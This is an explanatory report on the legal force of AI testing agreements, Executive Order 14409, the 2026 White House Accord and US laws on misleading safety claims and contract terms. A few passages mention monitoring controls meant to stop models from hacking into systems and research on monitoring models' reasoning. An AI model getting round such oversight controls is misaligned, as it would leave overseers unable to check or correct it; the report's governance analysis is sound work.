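AI safety institutes and developers usually record the terms of voluntary testing in an access agreement. Britain has published three memoranda with leading developers, and each states that it is not legally binding. The United States has announced agreements with at least five developers but does not appear to have published any. A court could most easily enforce the promises of secrecy, which mainly protect the developer.

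### The forms an agreement can take

A contract is an agreement that the courts will enforce. A government and a developer could sign a testing contract in which the developer promises to supply each new model 30 days before release, and the government promises to store it securely and share the results.

A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of shared intentions, usually drafted so that it is not an enforceable contract. Officials and companies can negotiate one quickly and change it easily. However, a court can treat a memorandum as a contract, despite its title, if its contents meet the legal test for one.

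American agencies can also use a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 so that government laboratories could work with companies. Both sides contribute to a defined research project, and the government can supply staff, equipment and services but cannot pay the company. NIST required members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 companies and other organisations launched in 2024, to sign a CRADA.

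A confidentiality agreement is narrower than a testing agreement and limits what the recipient of information may do with it. It can be a separate document or part of a larger one. A developer might accept a non-binding memorandum about testing but insist on a binding confidentiality agreement before sending the government anything.

### When a court will enforce an agreement

American and English courts apply similar tests to decide whether an agreement is legally binding. They ask whether the parties intended to be bound, whether each gave something in exchange, whether the terms are certain enough, and whether the people who signed had authority to do so.

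Courts judge whether parties intended to be bound by what they wrote and did, not by what they privately thought. English judges normally presume that businesses mean their agreements to be binding, but a clear statement to the contrary defeats the presumption. US law puts less weight on a positive intention to be bound, but a stated intention not to be bound can stop a contract from forming. Anyone claiming a contract with the federal government must also show that both sides intended one. This would be hard to show for the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of company pledges, because CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports a description of the pledges that implies no legal duty.

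Lawyers call the thing given in exchange for a promise "consideration". It can be small, and another promise is enough. In a testing agreement, the developer might promise access and the government might promise to report any dangerous flaws it finds. If only the developer promises anything, there is usually no contract, although English law makes an exception for promises made in a formal document called a deed.

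Vague terms can also make an agreement unenforceable. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic business had agreed to negotiate with only one buyer, then sold to someone else. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a bare agreement to negotiate was too uncertain to enforce. A developer's promise to "explore" joint testing would probably fail for the same reason.

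An official's authority to make an agreement matters most in dealings with the US government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent had told farmers in Idaho that their wheat was insured when the regulations excluded it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay. A company that signs with a federal agency therefore takes the risk that the official has exceeded their authority. NIST has statutory power to make contracts, so the remaining risk for a developer is that the person who signed for NIST was not authorized to do so.

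Parties can make binding contracts under a non-binding agreement. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), the parties had declared that their long-term arrangement to sell English paper goods in America was not a legal agreement. The House of Lords held that the arrangement was unenforceable, but that individual orders placed and accepted under it were ordinary contracts. Similarly, a developer could be free to withhold its next model even though both sides were bound by the terms on which it had shared the previous one.

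### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding that "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

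Even if the parties had wanted to be bound, these terms, as NIST summarised them, would be hard to enforce. A developer could argue that an updated model was not a "major new" one. Access "prior to" release could come a month beforehand or only a few hours. The institute planned to provide feedback, which is weaker than promising it. The memoranda may be more precise, but their texts do not appear to be public.

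Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the memoranda "non-legally binding agreements". That is probably right, given their title, but the phrase is a reporter's interpretation and not a quotation from a clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company.

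On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not list the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic now have more or fewer obligations than in 2024. NIST called the new documents "agreements" and did not say whether they were memoranda, cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) or something else.

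The May agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and allow testing in classified environments. According to NIST, the drafters gave them the "flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI. This flexibility is useful to engineers who do not know what the next model will be able to do, but it also makes a firm duty to submit that model less likely.

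CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, presumably most of them under earlier arrangements. NIST did not break the figure down by company, and readers cannot tell from the total how often developers released models without first offering them to CAISI, or how dangerous those models were.

### The British memoranda

The British government has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They cover much more than safety, including public services, scientific research and data centres, and devote only a few sentences to testing.

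The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has a closing clause that describes it as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) uses the same words. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), also from the government, extends the clause to agreements the parties might make later.

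| Developer | Published | Most specific wording on testing | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 February 2025 | The parties "will continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks | None stated |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025 | The company will provide "priority technical access to its frontier models" | 36 months |

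Google DeepMind's promise is the strongest of the three, but the memorandum does not define "priority", state whether access comes before release, or fix how long the institute may keep testing. An English court would not consider these omissions, because the non-binding clause shows that the parties did not intend to make a contract.

Other details of the Google document fit that reading. It creates no financial commitments, and taking part does not help or harm Google in competitions for government work, so Britain has given up, at least on paper, the option of rewarding cooperation with an advantage in those competitions. The department signed on behalf of the Crown, so the department's break-up in July 2026 did not automatically end the memorandum, though neither side could have sued to enforce it.

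Developers also have arrangements with government institutes outside these memoranda. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda both mention existing partnerships with UK AISI, and ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reported in April 2026 that the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft arranged testing with both UK AISI and CAISI in May. The texts of these agreements do not appear to be public. They may include binding terms, a possibility the memoranda allow for by referring to "binding agreements".

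UK AISI has also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The  

*Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and early projects on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects. This collaboration is separate from the two sides' model testing. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary".

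An access agreement could make testing guidance binding by requiring the developer to follow a named guide, such as NIST AI 800-2. None of the three published British memoranda does this, and NIST has not said that any of its agreements do. Under the arrangements that are public, the institutes run their own tests, and developers can still choose how to run theirs.

### Which terms a court could enforce

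The table sets out what is public about the terms that matter most in a testing agreement.

| Term | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Access before and after release | Both, but the timing is unpublished | "Priority" access to Google DeepMind's models, with no timing |
| Models with reduced safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply them; any duty to do so is unpublished | Not in the three memoranda |
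| Classified testing | The 2026 agreements support it; the conditions are unpublished | Not in the three memoranda |
| Confidentiality | Unpublished | Google's memorandum refers to data privacy law; other terms are unpublished |
| Intellectual property | Unpublished | Not in the three memoranda |
| Publication of test results | Unpublished | Not in the three memoranda |
| Exit | Unpublished | Google's memorandum lasts 36 months; none of the three has a notice period |

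A promise to submit the next model is the least likely to be enforceable, because the model may not exist when the parties sign and they may disagree about whether it counts as new. A promise to remove a model's safeguards raises similar problems, because a developer can weaken them in many ways and to many degrees.

If a contract solved these problems and a developer still released a model without submitting it, the government could seek damages. But damages compensate for a loss, and a missed test causes taxpayers little measurable loss. The government could also ask a court to order the developer to hand over the model, but the model might well be public before the case was heard. The parties could agree in advance on a sum the developer would pay for each model it failed to submit, but the published memoranda contain no such term.

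Confidentiality is easier to enforce because the duty is clearer and the harm from a breach can be very large. In *Spectrum Sciences v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had breached a CRADA by disclosing a company's confidential information about equipment for assembling munitions. The CRADA statute also forbids the government to disclose trade secrets it obtains from a company under such an agreement. Even without a CRADA, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority may be committing a crime.

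English law can protect a developer's confidential information even if the developer has no contract with the government. Under the test in *Coco v Clark* (1969), a person who receives confidential information in circumstances that imply a duty of secrecy may not use it without permission. A developer that gave UK AISI the details of an unreleased model could probably rely on this rule. A clause stating that a memorandum is not binding would not necessarily remove a duty that arises from how the parties behaved.

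Secrecy obligations can also bind the developer's staff. Engineers who take part in classified tests normally need security clearance and must sign a secrecy agreement with the government. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book he published without the review his agreement required. An engineer who learned from a classified test that a model was dangerous might not be allowed to tell the public why.

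Terms on intellectual property could also be enforceable if they were specific. The developer will normally want to keep all rights in its model, and the government will want to keep control of its test questions, which lose their value if they end up in training data. They must also decide who owns anything they invent together. For CRADAs, Congress has partly settled this by letting the company choose an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions that government staff make under the agreement.

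The US and British institutes published joint results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 the following month, so the 2024 agreements allowed publication in at least some cases. Nobody outside the parties knows whether a company can veto a report's publication. A clearly written veto would probably be enforceable, and it would matter most when the findings were bad.

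Either side can leave a non-binding arrangement at any time. Google DeepMind could stop sharing models before its 36-month arrangement ends, and the British government could only complain or cooperate less in other areas. Duties of confidence over what Google DeepMind had already shared could continue.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump added a second route to government testing on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House's full text of the order, concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities. It gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, while NIST is only one of the bodies consulted.

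Section 3(a) requires several agencies to create a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold.

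Section 3(b) required the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. If a developer plans to give a bank early access on 31 October, for example, the government could have the model from 1 October, and the public might not get it until well after the bank.

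An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The shorter period delays developers less in a fast-moving market, but it also gives evaluators less time. The Congressional Research Service says possible gaps in the system include a review too short to find the risks, developers declining to take part, and a definition of covered models that is too narrow.

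Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials can still use powers that Congress has given them elsewhere, which section 5(a) expressly preserves.

The order does not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and it sets no penalty for refusing. But the NSA has to build its tests whatever the developers want, and it could run them on any model it can obtain. In that sense, Breaking Defense (2026) was right to report that, although most of the system was voluntary, there was "no opting-out of the NSA oversight".

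Developers cannot enforce the order either. Section 3(b) calls for "appropriate" protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, but section 5(c) rules out any right enforceable against the government. A company whose model leaked during the 30 days would need a separate agreement or another law to sue under. Leaks are a serious concern for developers because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

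### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House briefed companies the next day. It planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

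Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended or heard about those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, based on their accounts, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to the public release but leaves less time to fix problems found in testing.

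The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI directly. By early December there was no sign of publication, nor any public account of how the framework fits with developers' existing agreements with CAISI.

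The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The tests could remain classified under both changes.

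### Whether the framework is voluntary in practice

Some critics argue that companies have no real choice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes this argument most fully. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls that led to the June shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner concludes that a company that has watched the government shut off a rival's product will treat its requests as mandatory.

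*What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. When Trump signed the order, the paper's author had predicted that it would create an involuntary system of prior approval.

*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, puts more weight on incentives. Companies that take part help choose the trusted partners, which could give them a commercial advantage. Because the threshold is classified, a developer also has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Ropes & Gray adds that wide participation could make the framework an expected standard of care, so a company that stayed out would look careless.

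The administration replies that the framework is voluntary, as the order says, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) also records this emphasis. A White House spokeswoman, quoted by IAPP, described the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". OpenAI complied with a request, and no public evidence shows that it received a formal order. The company objected to the arrangement, saying it should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). But it also called cooperation the best way to reach a wider release.

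The timing weakens part of the critics' case, because the government restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to delay its broad launch before the framework was final. Neither company can have been punished for refusing to join it. The export controls rested on separate legal powers that the government had independently of Order 14409, and Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. These events are better evidence that the government has leverage over developers than that the framework is the source of that leverage.

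That leverage still affects how freely a developer can decide. No published evidence shows that CAISI's tests led to the export controls, but CAISI is part of the department that imposed them. A binding access agreement would reassure a developer on this point only if the government also promised to limit how it used what it learned.

A developer that felt coerced could argue, as the challengers successfully did in *Appalachian Power*, that an agency was treating a supposedly voluntary document as binding. It would have to show how officials applied a framework that the public cannot read, and risk a dispute with a government whose goodwill it needs. The administration's best evidence that reviews are voluntary would be a leading developer that declined one and then released its model without reprisal. Outsiders would struggle to recognise such a case while the framework and the list of participants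 remain secret.

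## Public safety pledges and the law on misleading statements

A company that announces on its website that it tests every model before release usually makes no contract with the people who read the announcement. They have given nothing in exchange, so they cannot sue over a broken promise as a party to a binding access agreement could. But some of them may rely on the announcement when they choose a product or buy shares, and American law penalises companies that mislead people making those decisions. A company that says it follows a voluntary testing guide can therefore become liable if it does not.

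### When a statement is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. It has to show that:

1. a company made a claim, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers
2. consumers who were misled were acting reasonably in the circumstances
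3. the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their decisions about a product

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it.

Suppose a developer announces that it followed NIST AI 800-2 to test a new model for dangerous cyber capabilities, but its staff had tried only one prompt and kept no record. The claim is false, and a business customer could reasonably take it to mean that the developer had run a proper evaluation. The main dispute would probably be over whether the claim was material. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but the developer could reply that few people choose a chatbot for its results on hacking tests. A bank that bought the model to work on its software could argue more convincingly that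 the claim mattered to its decision than someone who used the model for recipes.

A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because "we will test our next model" does not become a lie just because the company later changes its mind. The FTC has a better case if the company leaves the promise on its website after it stops testing.

### A case about a NIST standard

In 2016 the FTC took action against Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dental practices. The company had advertised that its software encrypted patients' records to an industry standard and helped dentists meet their legal duties on privacy. The FTC alleged that the company knew its software used a weaker method than the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST recommended.

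NIST could not have ordered Henry Schein, a private software company, to use its encryption standard, but the FTC used the standard to judge whether the company's advertising was true. Henry Schein agreed to pay $250,000, tell its customers about the problem and stop making misleading claims about encryption. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the FTC's argument.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can order the company to stop, and its orders often last 20 years and add new duties, such as regular outside security assessments. A company that breaks an order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle allegations that it had broken a 2012 FTC privacy order.

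Such an order could require a developer to follow a named testing guide, which would then bind only that developer. The FTC does not appear to have done this with any AI testing guide.

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that let consumers or the state attorney general sue. A competitor that loses business because of a rival's false advertising can sue under a federal law, the Lanham Act.

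### Misleading investors

Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of shares. An investor who sues under this rule must prove that the company acted knowingly or with extreme recklessness, which the FTC does not have to prove in a deception case. The investor must also show that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss.

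The standard is stricter for the registration statement a company files when it first sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company can be liable for a material error in that statement even if the error was innocent. This standard applies to AI developers that go public. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such a warning can help a company defend itself, but it would not excuse a false account of how it tests its models.

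The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company, shows how much the wording of a claim can matter. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's updates, and in 2023 the SEC sued over what SolarWinds had told the public about its security. On its website, SolarWinds had claimed to follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and described its passwords and its controls on who could use its systems.

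In July 2024 a federal judge in New York allowed the fraud claim over that statement to proceed, mainly because of its passages on passwords and access. He dismissed the claims about the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts because their general praise of its security was puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, before trial.

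### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

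The accord fills two pages, one of them for signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking into systems
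- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

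Neither Mascellino nor Duball mentions a role for CAISI or any testing guide in their accounts of the accord. An auditor could use NIST AI 800-2 or a method that the company designed itself.

The accord states no penalty for breaking it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026), and Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to CBS News, "almost like a constitution". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

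On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord, after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026) lists five commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
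| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who the auditor is, if the company names it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the company made the announcement, and what it contains |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord | Little, unless the company reports on the meeting |

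These commitments are more definite than the accord, but they are voluntary. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its commitment.

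If the FTC sued over a broken pledge, the company might argue that signing a document at the White House is political speech, which the Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument after a campaigner accused it of lying about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's press releases and letters could count as commercial speech, partly because they were aimed at customers. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without settling the question, so the defence might still succeed elsewhere.

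The companies take a greater legal risk when they report on their progress. A developer that tells customers an independent auditor is checking its controls is making a factual claim about the present. If the auditor has no access to those controls, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive without having to enforce the accord.

### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC was already interested in some of the signatories. The day after the signing, Walker (2026) reported on its investigation in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* and linked it to scrutiny of security incidents previously unknown to the public.

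On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* connects them with growing public concern about frontier models, while Axios describes the subject as "consumer harms". According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), a summary of the Axios story, each demand was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Most of these details came from one unnamed person, who also said the agency planned to make top AI executives testify about their products.

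The FTC has not publicly explained its legal theory beyond possible breaches of consumer protection law. The request for marketing materials would fit a deception case, in which the agency would compare what the companies told customers with their own records. Internal emails can be important evidence in such a case. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster testing and that the tests went ahead without proper security checks.

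The FTC could instead argue that the companies acted unfairly. It would have to show that they caused, or were likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. It would not have to show that a company made a false statement, so one that had said nothing about testing could still be liable. A private class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relies instead on a California law against computer intrusion, according to Duball.

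The companies probably know more than the public does, because Congress requires each demand to state the conduct under investigation and the law that applies to it. If either company formally challenged its demand, the challenge would normally become public and might reveal the FTC's theory. A demand for documents does not mean the FTC has found a violation, and many investigations end without a lawsuit.

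*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House task force. His role there should keep the agency well informed about what the companies have promised. It could also make suing them awkward, since the chairman would be accusing companies that his own task force had presented as partners.

### How well companies kept an earlier set of promises

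The Biden White House announced a similar set of voluntary commitments in July 2023. Seven companies made them at first, and 16 had done so by the time Apple joined a year later. The eight commitments included testing models internally and externally before release, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most detailed check on how the companies did. The researchers turned the commitments into a scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, each scored at least 60%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies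 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security could score zero if it kept the details secret to protect against theft, and a company that described its practices well could score highly even if its staff sometimes ignored them. The researchers attributed this uncertainty about conduct partly to the commitments, which created no way to monitor companies' actions or inform the public. They also found that the wording was often too vague to establish what a company had to do.

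No later study appears to have scored the same commitments, and it is too early to measure compliance with the 2026 accord. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, has graded leading developers in its AI Safety Index since 2024, but the index covers their safety practices in general, not just whether they kept particular promises.

### Why vague promises are safer

The law on misleading statements gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. One developer might say "we take testing seriously", while another says it tests every model for at least 14 days before release and follows a named guide. If both release a model after ten days of testing, only the second has said something false. The second has told the public more and has probably tested more carefully, but it is the one that the FTC or an investor can sue.

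A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the second developer to delete the number of days and say that the guide "informs" its work. The public would then know less about the testing, and the developer would have less reason to keep to the 14 days when a rival was about to release a model.

Developers also face pressure to make specific statements. Large customers often want precise answers about security before they buy, and a vague reply may lose the sale. The FTC can also act against a vague claim if reasonable consumers would understand it to mean something specific. Some US states now require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

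Under the accord, each company must have minimum internal standards by 31 January, but the White House has not announced any duty to publish them. If a company keeps its standards private, the FTC and investors have no public claim to compare with its conduct.

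## How a NIST document becomes a term of a government contract

A large customer can write the test it wants into the contract instead of relying on what a company chooses to publish about its testing. A seller that signs has agreed to carry out that test. The contract can also incorporate an outside document by reference, which means it names the document, and the contents become terms without being copied out. Whoever wrote the document needs no power over the seller and may never hear of the contract.

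The US government spends more than $700 billion a year on contracts, so its contract terms apply to many companies. Its most developed use of a voluntary NIST document in those contracts is for cybersecurity.

### SP 800-171 in defence contracts

NIST Special Publication 800-171, first published in 2015, explains how private organisations should protect government information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings of aircraft parts. Revision 2, from 2020, contains 110 requirements, which range from limiting who can log on to planning for a security breach. The publication does not by itself legally require any company to meet them.

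The Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, makes the publication binding through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. Contracting officers must put the clause in every contract except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, according to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. ND-ISAC is a non-profit through which defence companies share information about cyber threats. The contractor must pass the clause on to any subcontractor whose work involves the protected information or critical operational support, so it can bind a small machine shop that has never dealt with the Pentagon.

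An earlier version of the clause, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), listed minimum controls in a table and cited SP 800-53, a larger NIST catalogue, for their descriptions. In 2015 the department replaced the table with a reference to SP 800-171, and it later gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply.

A company commits to implementing SP 800-171 when it bids. Under a related provision on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a bidder "represents that it will implement" the document's requirements "by submission of this offer". A bidder that wants to depart from a requirement must explain in writing why the requirement does not apply or how another measure gives equal protection. The department's chief information officer decides the request before the award, and any variance the department accepts becomes part of the contract.

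The clause originally required contractors to follow whichever version of SP 800-171 was in effect when the department asked for bids. Because this reference was undated, each new NIST revision would have changed the duties in later contracts. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, but the department had already kept it from taking effect in its contracts by issuing a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from a purchasing regulation. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* records that contractors must follow Revision 2 instead, and they are still bound by it.

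Revision 3 also shows how much work a buyer may have to do before a guide can serve as a contract term. In an interview with Summit 7, a company that helps contractors comply, NIST's Ron Ross called the revision "clearly a better guidance document". It has only 97 requirements, but the number of points for an assessor to check rose from 320 to 422. Ross also said that NIST could never tell organisations how often to back up their data, because their circumstances differ. Revision 3 leaves blanks for such choices, which NIST lists in an appendix, and someone has to fill them in before an assessor can decide whether a contractor has complied.

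A buyer that adopted CAISI's draft on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, would need to choose the benchmarks, the number of attempts and how much effort the evaluator must put into drawing out the model's abilities. If it wanted to accept or reject the model based on the results, it would also need to set a pass mark.

### Certification and its suspension

For years the department mostly relied on contractors to assess themselves. It designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to check them. The programme has three levels, based on how sensitive the information is. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171.

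The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. According to the National Law Review, from 10 November 2026 many contractors would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor to win a contract. The department planned to finish introducing the programme in November 2028.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second phase, four months before it was due to start. A companion memo told officials to remove the outside certification requirements from requests for bids and existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites cost as a main reason for the suspension. The Small Business Administration had estimated that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800.

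The department then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. The suspension removed one way of verifying compliance, but contractors still have to meet Revision 2, and the department checks them through self-assessments and its own evaluations.

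### False claims for payment

A contractor that wrongly says it has complied can face liability under the False Claims Act of 1863, as well as a contract dispute. The Act penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim.

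The Act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, usually between 15% and 30%. An employee who knows that a contractor skipped a required test therefore has a financial reason to report it, and may have the records to prove it.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a company's false claim of compliance creates liability under the False Claims Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. Calling a requirement material in the contract does not settle the question. If officials knew about a breach and paid anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

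The Justice Department has reached a series of settlements over SP 800-171 and related cybersecurity terms:

| Announced | Company | Sum | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A defence contractor and the company that bought one of its businesses | $8.4 million | They did not give systems the security that their contracts required |
| December 2025 | Swiss Automation, a parts manufacturer | About $420,000 | It did not adequately protect technical drawings |
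| June 2026 | LOGZONE, a logistics company | $507,144 | It lacked required controls while working on two Navy contracts |
| September 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace | $2,042,518 | A business unit did not meet a defence contract's cybersecurity requirements |

LOGZONE had given itself a perfect score of 110, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government auditors examined the company in 2024 and gave it a negative score, which is possible because the scoring method deducts up to five points for each missing requirement. The Department of Justice alleged that the failures lasted from May 2021 to March 2025.

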